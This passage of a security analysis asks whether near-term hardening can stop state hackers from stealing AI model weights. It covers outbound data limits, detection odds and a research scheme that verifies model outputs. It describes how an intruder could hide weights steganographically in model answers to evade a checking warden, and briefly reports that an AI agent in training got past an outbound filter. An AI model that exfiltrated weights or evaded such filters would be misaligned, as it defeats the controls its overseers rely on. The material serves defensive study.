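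Ablon and Bogart similarly write that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and that a few spares may be enough backup. A second layer of security may make an attacker risk two zero-days instead of one, but a state can draw both from its stockpile.

Hardening seems to change which products attackers target. ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* reports that attacks through browsers fell to a historical low in 2025, while business products accounted for a record 43 of the 90 vulnerabilities. According to Cybersecurity Dive, state groups concentrated on networking and security equipment, which often lacks tools to detect an intruder. One would expect this pattern if browsers had become harder to attack and business equipment had not, but attackers may also have become better at hiding attacks on browsers. An AI company that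 hardens its servers but not its network equipment may only shift attacks to that equipment.

### Skilled people and diplomatic trouble

Skilled people are harder to replace than exploits. A full-sized OC5 operation employs 1,000 of them, as many each year as ten routine operations, and its budget would pay for a hundred routine operations. A government that runs one gives up a great deal of other spying.

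China may not feel the shortage of people much. RAND cites testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and 1,000 people is less than 0.6% of that. Most of the 175,000 probably lack the expertise RAND's definition requires, which is years ahead of public knowledge. But China can also draw on people outside its intelligence services. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Cybersecurity Dive that Chinese zero-day development involves industry, academia and government.

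The diplomatic damage from exposure is the hardest to estimate. The Russian group that read Microsoft executives' email increased its password guessing after Microsoft discovered the intrusion, so embarrassment evidently did little to deter it. A government might respond more harshly to the theft of its country's most valuable AI model than to the theft of email, perhaps with sanctions or tighter controls on chip exports, but that is a guess. Even a large D matters little unless d, the chance of discovery, is high.

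### Pushing a theft out of the routine class

The best argument that hardening deters a capable state is that its intelligence service can give top priority to only a few operations. If hardening makes the weights too difficult to steal in a routine operation, someone in the service has to argue that they deserve one of those few places ahead of, say, another country's military plans. The state might decide that they don't, even if it could steal the weights and would have done so in a routine operation.

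Quick measures mostly come from RAND's SL3 benchmark, but RAND thinks it takes SL4 to stop most routine state operations. SL4 adds isolated storage and limits on output built into the hardware, among other things. A company that has taken only the quick measures would probably stop some routine operations, but others could still succeed.

A state could also repeat routine operations until one succeeds. Suppose a top-priority operation costs the full $1 billion and succeeds 85% of the time, as in the earlier example of a company that had taken the quick measures. Each successful theft then costs about $1.2 billion on average. A routine operation costs $10 million, so its average cost per successful theft is $10 million divided by its chance of success. Routine operations remain cheaper until that chance falls below about 0.9%. If people are the scarce resource and the top-priority operation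 lasts three years, the threshold is about 2.8%. A year of hardening seems very unlikely to reduce a routine operation's chance of success that far.

This calculation somewhat underestimates the defender because it treats each attempt as independent, when the barrier that stopped the first operation may well stop the second. A failed attempt can also alert the company. And a state whose routine operation fails could try one that costs two or three times as much, which is still well short of $1 billion. Hardening probably moves the state gradually from routine operations toward top-priority ones, rather than all at once.

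The argument is stronger for the attacks an AI company is likely to face in an ordinary year. Cisco Talos reported that its investigations of China-linked activity rose by nearly 75% in 2025, and a service running that many operations has other targets. Several states may also be trying to steal the weights. If three of them each run one routine operation with an independent 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If hardening cuts each operation's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 49%. Some of those states may be unable to mount a top-priority operation if the routine one fails.

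### Whether the weights already rank that high

None of this helps against a state that has already made the weights a top priority. Governments don't publish their target lists, so the evidence on whether any state has done so is indirect. The draft SL5 standard assumes that a company should prepare for an OC5 operation, but that is a planning decision and only weak evidence of what any government is doing now.

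A top-priority theft might cost as much as $1 billion. At the training costs that RAND cited for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, a state with enough chips could train several such models for that amount. A state would therefore need a reason other than price to steal a model, such as saving time, being unable to buy enough chips, or gaining abilities that its own researchers can't reproduce.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, may supply some of those abilities without a break-in. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony given to a US House subcommittee in June, warned that foreign rivals can use distillation on a large scale to speed up their own AI development. Chris Meserole is the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As long as distillation works, stealing the weights is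 worth only the difference between the original model and the distilled copy. That difference grows if a developer withholds its models' strongest abilities from ordinary customers, because outsiders then have fewer outputs to copy.

Stealing model weights will probably rise among a state's priorities in any case. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that others have more reason to steal models as the models become more valuable. Greenblatt also argues that each level of security has to be good enough until the next one replaces it, by which time the models are more capable. By the same reasoning, quick measures might keep theft out of a state's top priorities this year but fail to do so two years later, before the long-lead measures are ready.

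### Eighty to ninety per cent over two years

In an online exchange in late 2024, two commenters disagreed about whether anything could protect the weights from a state that did rank them that high. One argued that AI developers would need "state-proof" security once AI made AI research ten times faster. The other, who posts as jbash and used to work in formal security, replied that no such security exists.

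The first commenter then gave a definition under which even a top-priority Chinese effort should have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The commenter thought RAND's SL5 roughly matched this, but RAND's definition is weaker because it covers only "most" top-priority operations, which could mean 51%.

At first the two had different attackers in mind. jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the three main goals of the entire Chinese state, as important as its own survival and more important than Taiwan. jbash wrote that no measures, including RAND's, would give 80% protection against that for two years, short of not creating the model at all. The first commenter explained that the phrase meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, which is RAND's OC5. jbash accepted that this was a somewhat weaker attacker but still thought it unreasonable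 to expect to protect a file in use for two years.

A company could meet this definition of "state-proof" security and still have a substantial chance of losing a model that it kept for long enough. If the risk is the same every year, an 80% to 90% chance of keeping the weights for two years means a 5% to 11% chance of losing them in any one year, and a 23% to 43% chance of losing them over five years.

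Neither commenter offered a calculation. The 80% to 90% is a target, and jbash's reply rests on experience in security work. jbash complained more specifically that companies would never adopt the isolation and supply-chain controls in RAND's plan, and would instead install something inadequate and call it equivalent. Asked for a better strategy, jbash leaned towards preparing for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that developers would do this either, because they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

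Even if jbash is right that hardening wouldn't prevent a determined state from eventually getting the weights, hardening could still make the state give up other operations to get them. That may not help the company, which would still lose its weights.

### What AI has done to the costs

AI has become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that several of these figures are out of date. Meserole testified that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model also had the highest success rate per token across a range of autonomous tasks, so it got more done with a given amount of computing. The institute published that evaluation in April 2026. Success in a simulation suggests that attackers can automate work that used to need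 skilled people, though it doesn't show how the model would do against a company with a security team watching.

The price of finding flaws has fallen too. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that let an attacker crash any server running the affected software. The whole search cost about $20,000, and the run that found the flaw cost less than $50. Both figures are far below the $500,000 in RAND's example, though a flaw that crashes a server is worth much less than one that gives an attacker control. In a test of writing exploits for Firefox, Mythos succeeded 181 times, compared with twice for Claude Opus 4.6.

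Experts disagree about how sudden the change was. Meserole told Congress that the latest models continued a trend visible for years, and cited a forecast from early 2025 that had nearly predicted their scores on a programming test. Joyce (2026), a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that the development of zero-day exploits had "gone exponential". Joyce had been warning for more than a year that AI would change the balance between attack and defence. The two accounts are compatible, since steady progress on a test can make a difficult task suddenly practical. The members of Meserole's organisation sell the models, and a steady trend is more reassuring for them than a sudden jump.

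Software that does the work of experts probably helps routine operations more than top-priority ones. An OC5 operation already has 1,000 experts. A routine operation with 100 people gains much more if software does the work of several hundred others, and it may then get past barriers that used to require a larger team. This weakens the best argument for added cost, because the gap between routine and top-priority operations shrinks while the weights become more valuable. A stolen model that is good at finding software flaws could even find new zero-days to replace those the thief used up to get it.

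AI also helps defenders, and AI companies are unusually well placed to benefit because they can run their newest models on their own code before anyone else has access to them. One of Meserole's examples is an AI system that found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite during a 2024 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give selected defenders early access to such abilities.

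If defenders search thoroughly enough, they could also raise the rediscovery rate, making a stockpile less worth keeping. Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.7% a year comes from a period when people could examine only a small part of the world's software, so two groups seldom found the same flaw. Suppose AI raised the rate to 50% a year. A state with fifty zero-days would then lose 25 a year without using any, and would have to find as many new ones to keep its stockpile the same size. But it would also have less reason to save a zero-day for a better target, and might use it on an AI company sooner.

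Defenders only get this benefit if they install the fixes. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and Cisco Talos found that China-linked groups exploited newly disclosed flaws almost immediately in 2025. According to Aspen Digital, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations in June 2026 to act "in months, not years". Aspen Digital considers the usual practice of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks and months to be broken. RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes very frequent updating, which matters more now than it did in 2024 because attackers can write exploits for known flaws long before a company that waits a month to update has fixed them.

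## How limits on outbound data slow a theft

An outbound limit caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It is one of the few quick measures whose effect depends little on how rich the attacker is.

Limits on outbound data slow the theft of model weights because weights are much larger than most secrets. An encryption key takes up a few dozen bytes, and a list of secret agents might fit in one email, so any limit that let a company keep working would also let those out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the defender also benefits because the machines running a language model do predictable work and send out mostly text. Heavy customer demand helps the attacker, since the data centres that serve it often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out.

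### How the limit works

The limit applies at the boundary between the machines that hold the weights and everything else, including the rest of the company's network. Every outbound connection has to pass through a gateway there, so the company first has to find all the connections.

The gateway then counts the bytes going out, which it can do for each account, each server and the whole site. The total for the site matters most, because an attacker can get around a limit on each account by using many accounts. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a limit on how fast one login can use the model, with 100 tokens a second as an example. A token can carry about 16 bits, so at that speed one account would need about 158 years to receive a terabyte, but a thousand accounts together would need only 58 days.

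The limits apply only to outgoing data. RAND describes a server for researchers with two connections. One accepts as much code and data as they want to send, and the other returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. When outgoing data reaches the limit, a gateway can slow it down, cut the connection, or block the unusual part and alert the security team.

The limit also has to be adjustable, because a growing business needs to send more data. An administrator can change a software limit by typing in a new number, but changing a limit built into the hardware requires somebody to go to the data centre and replace equipment.

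Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. Its security systems can block traffic when an unusually high volume suggests that someone is copying the weights. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. This implies that they were not yet that low. Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Its report on its wider security standard lists the limits among measures against non-state attackers, so it was not claiming that they would stop a state.

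### How long a copy takes

The time a thief needs to copy the weights through a limited connection is:

T = S / (k × B × f)

S is the size of the weights, and k is the factor by which the thief can shrink them before sending them. B is the amount of data that the limit lets out each day, and f is the share of that amount that the thief can use without being noticed. The table applies the formula to a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes):

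| Situation | k | B | f | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief can use the whole flow | 1 | 1,000 GB a day | 100% | 1 day |
| The thief has to hide in ordinary traffic | 1 | 1,000 GB a day | 0.5% | 200 days |
| The same, with the weights shrunk tenfold | 10 | 1,000 GB a day | 0.5% | 20 days |
| A limit of 5% of the weights a year | 1 | 0.137 GB a day | 100% | 20 years |
| The same, with the weights shrunk tenfold | 10 | 0.137 GB a day | 100% | 2 years |

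The 5% limit is RAND's example for SL4. Under it, a theft would take two years even if the thief shrinks the weights tenfold and uses all the outbound data the limit allows.

A defender doesn't know k and should not assume that it is 1. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight takes up only four bits, so a thief may not need the full precision of the original. Many large models also consist of specialised parts, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities. It advises companies to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found, mainly in tests on small open models, that a thief could shrink weights much further than standard practice would suggest. A company that bases its limit on the size of its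 files has therefore probably set it far too high. RAND also warns that limiting outbound data may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

The permitted flow, B, rises with the number of customers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, so 1,000 gigabytes a day would serve about 33 million people. Ten times as many customers would shorten the theft as much as shrinking the weights tenfold. Pictures and speech take up far more data than text. A 300-kilobyte image contains as much data as ten days of one user's text, so a company that adds images to its product may have to raise the limit several-fold.

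### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

The last factor, f, depends on how well a thief can disguise the data, which is what Rinberg and colleagues studied. They imagine that an intruder has taken over an inference server, a machine that runs the model for customers. Sending the weights out openly would be obvious, so the intruder hides pieces of them in innocent-looking answers from the model, a technique called steganography. An accomplice with a customer account collects the answers and reassembles the weights. A company can filter out long strings of numbers or improbable text, but a careful intruder can write answers that pass both filters.

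Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on a language model's answers being almost reproducible. For each position in the answer, the model calculates how likely every possible token is, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer.

The company therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server checks a random sample of the logged answers to see whether the model would have generated the same tokens. An intruder who has changed an answer to hide data in it will usually have used some tokens that the model would not have generated. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the server can process a finished text in one pass instead of token by token.

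The match isn't perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. When researchers gave OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, about 95% of the points in the answers had a single continuation and about 5% had two. An intruder can hide data only where the verification server would accept more than one token.

Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a game, so that they can prove how much an intruder could get out:

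1. The intruder and the accomplice agree on a code.
2. The intruder receives n random bits, which stand for the weights, and a seed.
3. The intruder writes an answer that contains the bits in hidden form.
4. A warden, which knows the seed, flags the answer or lets it through.
5. If the answer gets through, the accomplice tries to recover the bits.

The thieves win if the accomplice recovers every bit. The company is secure if the warden rarely flags honest answers and the thieves win barely more often than by guessing, which works once in 2ⁿ attempts.

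If the warden would accept A different tokens at some position, the intruder's choice among them conveys at most log₂ A bits. This limit is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, three bits for eight, and about 16 bits for the whole vocabulary. The sum of these limits over all positions is the most that any scheme could hide in the answer.

The researchers measured this limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They took 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and had the models write up to 500 tokens in reply to each. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the capacity without being detected, so the theft would take over 200 times as long. If full capacity means 16 bits per token, the intruder could hide about one bit in every 12 or 13 tokens.

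They also prove a tighter limit for a company that keeps the seed from the accomplice and gives the intruder little time to search for useful answers. The intruder then gets only slightly more than p × log₂ q bits per token, where p is the share of positions with more than one acceptable token and q is the number of acceptable tokens at those positions. The researchers roughly estimate p at 2% and q at 2, which gives about one bit per 50 tokens. They call this a very simplified picture, since an intruder might find prompts that raise p.

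The paper's abstract gives the rate of false alarms as below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. The higher rate would produce about five false alarms in a 500-token answer, and the lower rate about one in every 20 such answers. A company that wanted to hold back every answer with a flagged token could perhaps tolerate the lower rate but not the higher one.

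According to the paper, a 1-terabyte model with "1000Gb" of traffic a day would also take about one day to steal without the check and more than 200 days with it. Those times are right if "Gb" means gigabytes, which fits the paper's assumption elsewhere of 1 terabyte of text a day. But "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits are only 125 gigabytes, so the times would then be eight days and 1,600 days.

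The 200-fold slowdown is also measured against an intruder who fills the whole outflow with stolen data. Customers would then receive gibberish and complain, so the check would slow the theft by less if the intruder was already hiding the data with some care.

The figure of 200 days is too pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the accomplice can read every answer the company sends. Even a state would find it hard to disguise enough accounts as ordinary customers to receive a tenth of a large company's traffic. If it did, f would fall to 0.05% and the theft would take 2,000 days, or 200 days with the weights shrunk tenfold.

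### Whether the check would hold against a top-tier state

The proofs give the intruder full control of the inference server, but they depend on several things that the intruder must not be able to do:

- Tamper with the verification server or use it to leak the weights.
- Send answers that the company doesn't log, or alter the logs.
- Predict or influence which answers the company checks.
- Choose the random numbers used to write the answers.
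- Send signals in other ways, for example through the timing of replies.
- Take the hardware.

A top-tier state might manage several of these. An attacker who takes over an inference server may well be able to reach the logging system next. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several verification servers, each with its own team and largely cut off from other networks. Isolating these servers is more realistic than isolating the main service, since a verification server can work slowly and sends out little except its verdicts. Rinberg and colleagues present the scheme mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5.

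The paper is also inconsistent about who chooses the random seeds. Its description of the attacker allows outsiders to choose them, but its appendix rules this out and warns that the protection gets much worse if an attacker can influence the randomness. A company using the scheme would have to choose the seeds itself.

The researchers distinguish three speeds of theft. In a fast theft, the intruder controls perhaps 10,000 servers, and each sends out a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives the security team a chance to step in. A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may be out of date by the time it finishes.

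To force a careful thief to work slowly, a company needs both a limit on the site's total outbound data and a way to check answers afterwards. Checking does little against a fast theft. Each of the 10,000 servers would have to send only 100 megabytes of a 1-terabyte model, which might be an ordinary day's traffic, so the total limit has to prevent that. But without the check, f, the share of traffic that can hide stolen data, stays high. If an intruder could hide data in 10% of the traffic (an invented figure), a limit of 1,000 gigabytes a day would let 1 terabyte out in ten days, or in one day if the thief compressed it tenfold.

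### Limits in software and in hardware

A company can set an outbound limit in the gateway's software within a year, which makes it a quick measure. But an intruder with administrator rights over the gateway can raise the limit, exempt one destination or stop the counting. The limit therefore delays the theft by T or by the time the intruder needs to get those rights, whichever is shorter. Suppose T is 200 days but a state needs three weeks to take over the gateway. The theft then takes three weeks, plus perhaps a day to copy the weights without the limit.

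Companies can make that harder without new hardware by running the gateway on its own machines, giving it different administrators from the inference servers, and requiring two people to approve any change. RAND's SL4 benchmark also requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of changes to the code around the weights, so that an intruder with several stolen accounts can't push one through overnight. A state with dozens of zero-days may still get past all this, but it has to break into one more system that the company watches closely. Software controls also fail against less capable opponents. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training got past an outbound filter.

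The version that takes longer to put in place sets the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that physically can't carry more data. RAND places this at SL4 and applies it to every continuous connection out of the protected area, with a combined total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights a year. Its SL3 benchmark limits only some of the ways people and programs reach the weights. SL4 also requires all connections to pass through simple, special-purpose chips that can't run an intruder's code. With these measures in place, an intruder can't use an administrator's password to raise the limit.

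A company could probably put a slow, inexpensive cable on a rarely used storage server within a few months, but protecting the copies of the weights in daily use takes years. RAND suspects that ordinary cloud services can't provide the necessary separation, so a company that rents its servers would need a special arrangement or its own data centre.

For SL5, RAND adds a limit of 50 gigabytes a month on everything that leaves an isolated network, including discs and paper. Under this limit alone, a thief could take 1 terabyte of weights in 20 months, or in two months if the weights were compressed to a tenth of their size. But the SL4 limit on network connections still applies, and several people have to approve anything that someone takes out.

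### Why the experts disagreed

RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting outbound data. Some argued that limits are incredibly useful for preventing theft and barely restrict legitimate work. Others thought limits were ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming that work.

People probably disagree about cost partly because they have different systems in mind. For a 1-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year allows 137 megabytes of outbound data a day. A company that sends its customers 1,000 gigabytes a day sends over 7,000 times as much, so it can't apply that limit to its whole service. It could divide the service among more than 7,000 separate installations, each with its own limit, but an intruder who controlled all of them could still send out the full 1,000 gigabytes a day.

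Researchers inside the company can work comfortably under a strict limit. An allowance of 400 kilobytes an hour is about 65,000 words, far more than anyone can read in that time. But it is unworkable for engineers whose tools need to copy out large parts of a model. RAND acknowledges that popular software for finding faults and studying how models work gives users full access to the weights, which SL3 doesn't allow.

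RAND's own examples show how easily limits get loosened for convenience. It suggests limiting outbound data to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or under 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But it also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with up to 50 accounts, which would allow 600 gigabytes a year. An intruder with one account would need 83 years to copy the model, but a state that can hijack one account can probably hijack several. With all 50, copying the model would take 20 months, or two months if the weights were compressed to a tenth of their size.

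The disagreement about the value of these limits is harder to settle. The enthusiasts are right about the arithmetic as long as the limit stays in force, because even a thief with full control of the inference servers would then need weeks or months. The sceptics' best reply is that a top-tier state would disable the limit. A company with a software limit would therefore probably gain more by protecting the gateway from its own administrators' accounts than by halving the number of gigabytes allowed out. The value of the extra time also depends on how likely someone is to notice the intruder during the transfer.

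### Ways round the limit

A gateway controls only the data that passes through it, so it can't stop a thief from carrying a drive out of the building. RAND's SL4 benchmark bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near the protected machines.

An attacker can also get around a limit by stealing a less protected copy of the weights. A company may keep weights for training, research and public use in different places, and some models also run on another organisation's premises. Each copy needs its own limit. Sometimes the full weights have to leave legitimately, for example when the company opens a new data centre, and an intruder could try to divert that transfer. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every such transfer.

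Backups are a particular problem. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies encrypted weights from a backup service and then needs only the key from the main servers. A typical 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so even with a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, it could be sent out in less than a third of a second.

The limit does little against distillation either, because distillation uses only answers that the company meant to send. Rinberg and colleagues say that distillation needs different defences, such as restrictions on how much each customer can ask.

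## Whether state intruders are caught in time

Slowing down a copy helps the company only if someone notices the intruder and stops the transfer before it finishes. At a February 2021 hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (*Open Hearing*, 2022), its chairman, Mark Warner, granted that a leading state's "A team" will probably get into almost any ordinary company. He added that companies still have to make it harder for such intruders to succeed once inside. Several quick measures do this, but the best intruders have often stayed hidden for longer than it would take to copy a model.

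### From a trace to a cut connection

Every control an intruder has to get around adds a step, and each step can leave a trace. If logging in takes a second proof of identity, an intruder with a stolen password also has to register a device, steal a login token or trick somebody. If only a few accounts can reach the weights, the intruder has to find one of them and move from system to system to get to it. If a limit on outbound data slows the transfer, the intruder has to keep sending data for weeks instead of hours. In a badly defended network, an intruder can skip these steps and may never do anything that looks odd.

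The last of these effects could be large for a patient intruder. Kevin Mandia, then head of the American security company FireEye, told senators that in 2020 the SolarWinds intruders would spend three hours on his company's systems one day, stay away for a week and come back for a couple of hours, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. A transfer that runs day and night for 20 days takes 480 hours. At three hours a week, the same intruders would have needed about three years to spend that long on FireEye's systems. This comparison overstates the defender's advantage a little, because data hidden in customer traffic is harder to spot than someone typing commands, but an intruder running a continuous transfer can't stay away for a week.

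A trace of an intruder is useless until somebody acts on it. A system has to log it, and a rule has to turn the log entry into an alert. Somebody then has to realise what the alert means, which is difficult when most alerts are harmless. Finally, somebody needs the authority to cut the connection immediately, even if that takes the product offline for millions of customers. Deciding in advance who has that authority costs a company almost nothing compared with the other quick measures.

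### The odds of catching a copy

Suppose an intruder runs the same risk of discovery every day. The chance that the company catches the intruder before the copy is complete is then:

P(caught before completion) = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

The term e^(−T/τ) is the chance that the intruder stays hidden for all of T, the time needed, where τ is the mean time to discovery and e is about 2.718.

The best public figures for τ come from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for other organisations. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which suspected Chinese groups used the BRICKSTORM backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder back in) and stayed undetected for 393 days on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days across all Mandiant investigations in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median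 for espionage was 122 days.

The 393 days are an average, which is what the formula needs, but the other two figures are medians. If the daily risk is constant, the mean is about 1.44 times the median, which gives 20 days for all intrusions and 176 days for espionage. The table shows the results for copies that take one day, 20 days and 200 days, as in the earlier example of a 1-terabyte model:

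| Kind of intruder | τ | 1 day | 20 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions, using the median as if it were the mean | 14 days | 7% | 76% | Almost 100% |
| All intrusions, median converted to a mean | 20 days | 5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Espionage, median converted to a mean | 176 days | 0.6% | 11% | 68% |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days | 0.3% | 5% | 40% |

Against the average intruder, slowing the copy from one day to 20 turns an almost certain loss into a better than even chance of catching the thief. Against BRICKSTORM's operators, it raises that chance from 0.3% to 5%. Only very slow transfers make much difference against them. If the copy takes two years, as in RAND's example of a hardware limit with the weights shrunk tenfold, the chance of catching them reaches 84%.

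Because only the ratio of the copying time T to the mean time to discovery τ matters, making the copy ten times slower helps exactly as much as finding intruders ten times faster. To catch nine out of ten thieves during a 200-day copy, a company would need a mean time to discovery of 87 days, about half the converted figure for espionage. For a 20-day copy, it would need less than nine days, a twentieth of that figure. The 87-day target looks achievable for a company that watches a small number of servers closely, while the nine-day target would take an exceptional security team.

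The formula also assumes that the company throws the intruder out as soon as it discovers the theft. If the response takes r days, the company has to discover the theft at least r days before the copying ends, so T becomes T − r. With a response time of eight days, the chance of stopping the average intruder during a 20-day copy falls from 63% to 45%, and a one-day copy always succeeds. Many companies take much longer than eight days. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) cites the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, which reported that companies took an average of 207 days to identify a breach in 2020 and another 73 to contain it, which would be too slow to stop a 20-day copy.

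### Why dwell time is only a rough guide

Mandiant's overall figure overstates how quickly defenders detect intruders. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand money, which ends the dwell time even if the victim's security team noticed nothing. Victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Someone stealing model weights sends no ransom note, so the espionage figure is a better guide.

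An average can also combine intruders who differ widely in how long they go undiscovered. Suppose the careless half of a group has a mean time to discovery of 20 days and the careful half 766 days (invented numbers that average 393). If copying the weights takes 20 days, the company has a 63% chance of catching a careless intruder in that time but less than a 3% chance of catching a careful one. A top-tier state attacker presumably belongs to the careful half. Mandiant found a similar split in its own cases. A minority of intruders who stayed hidden for a long time, often on equipment at the edge of the network, were largely responsible for the rise from 11 days to 14.

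Investigators often don't know when an intrusion began. Yoder and colleagues had trouble working out how BRICKSTORM's operators first got in, because many victims had already deleted the logs from that time. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs, which would cover less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion. Intrusions could therefore have lasted longer than recorded.

Other differences favour an AI company. Dwell time includes weeks when an intruder does nothing, whereas one who is copying terabytes has to be active. The victims of BRICKSTORM included law firms and outsourcing companies, whose valuable documents are spread over many computers. A company with its weights on a few servers can watch those servers much more closely than a law firm can watch all its files. Nobody has published a mean time to discovery for intruders on servers like these, so it is hard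 to tell how much sooner than 393 days an AI company could find one.

### Three discoveries and what they came too late to save

Ordinary security controls have exposed some of the most capable operations on record. The best example is the SolarWinds campaign, which FireEye uncovered. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff asked the employee and learned that someone else had registered the phone.

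Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* reports that the alert initially had a severity of zero, so someone who worked through alerts in order of severity might never have reached it. A quick measure clearly made the intruders easier to detect. FireEye required a second proof of identity, and without that rule the intruders would have had no reason to register a phone.

FireEye then put about 100 people on the investigation. After exhausting almost every other lead, they took apart the SolarWinds software on one of their servers and found the malicious code in it. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the code the next day. Mandia concluded that FireEye had faced "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities".

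By then the intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months and had stolen tools that it used to test its customers' security. None of the tools contained a zero-day. FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures to make the tools less useful to the thieves, but an AI company has no such remedy for stolen weights.

The campaign's other victims did much worse at detecting it. The malicious update had circulated since March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it. Warner said the intruders actually spied on about a hundred companies and government agencies. Only FireEye publicly reported the intrusion, which suggests that each victim had roughly a 1% chance of exposing the operation in nine months, although others may have noticed something odd and kept quiet.

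In the second case, the US State Department caught a Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, reading officials' email with login tokens the group had forged. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, the intruders had been reading email since at least 15 May 2023. The department noticed something unusual on 15 June. The next day, a rule its staff had written, known as Big Yellow Taxi, set off several alerts about access to mailboxes. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

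The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence, so whether victims could catch the operation depended partly on which licence they had bought. Microsoft had not detected the intrusion itself, and the group had also got into the mailboxes of 21 other organisations.

The response was slower than the detection. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft invalidated the stolen key behind the forged tokens on 24 June, eight days after the department's call. But it also says Microsoft only found out on about 26 June that the group was using this key, so the delay may have been a few days longer. Between 21 and 24 June the intruders got into six more of the department's accounts, even though its security team already knew about the intrusion. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails in all.

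In June 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed Operation Triangulation, an attack on iPhones that it had noticed while monitoring its own Wi-Fi network for mobile devices, when several phones sent suspicious traffic. The attackers, whom Kaspersky did not name, had chained four zero-days and delivered them in a message that the phone's owner never had to open. Hardly any company could have kept them out. But the spyware had to send the data it collected over a network, and Kaspersky could watch the network even though it couldn't see inside the phones. The spyware could collect microphone recordings, photos and locations, and it may have done so for up to four years, since the oldest traces of infection dated from 2019.

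If these intruders had been copying model weights, most of them would have finished. Several months at FireEye and almost six weeks at the State Department are both enough time for a 20-day copy, and four years is enough for a 200-day one. A limit that stretched the copying to 200 days would certainly have saved the weights at the State Department and probably at FireEye.

All three discoverers were also unusually good at detecting intrusions. FireEye and Kaspersky investigate them professionally, and the State Department is such an obvious target that it had written its own detection rules and paid for extra logs. An AI company could copy these practices within a year, but it would need staff who investigate even alerts rated severity zero.

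### Intruders who stayed

BRICKSTORM's operators hid their backdoor on appliances, such as network equipment and the servers that manage virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). Ordinary monitoring software doesn't run on these devices, and security teams often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. Some of the monitoring that a company adds in its first year would therefore miss the intruders.

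They also did very little that would draw attention as they moved through the networks. Yoder and colleagues found that the intruders logged in with real passwords, which they had probably captured on the appliances they controlled. In at least two cases they copied whole virtual machines that held login data, took the files they wanted and deleted the copies, in one example within half an hour. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. In several cases they downloaded a company's source code from its internal website, as an employee would.

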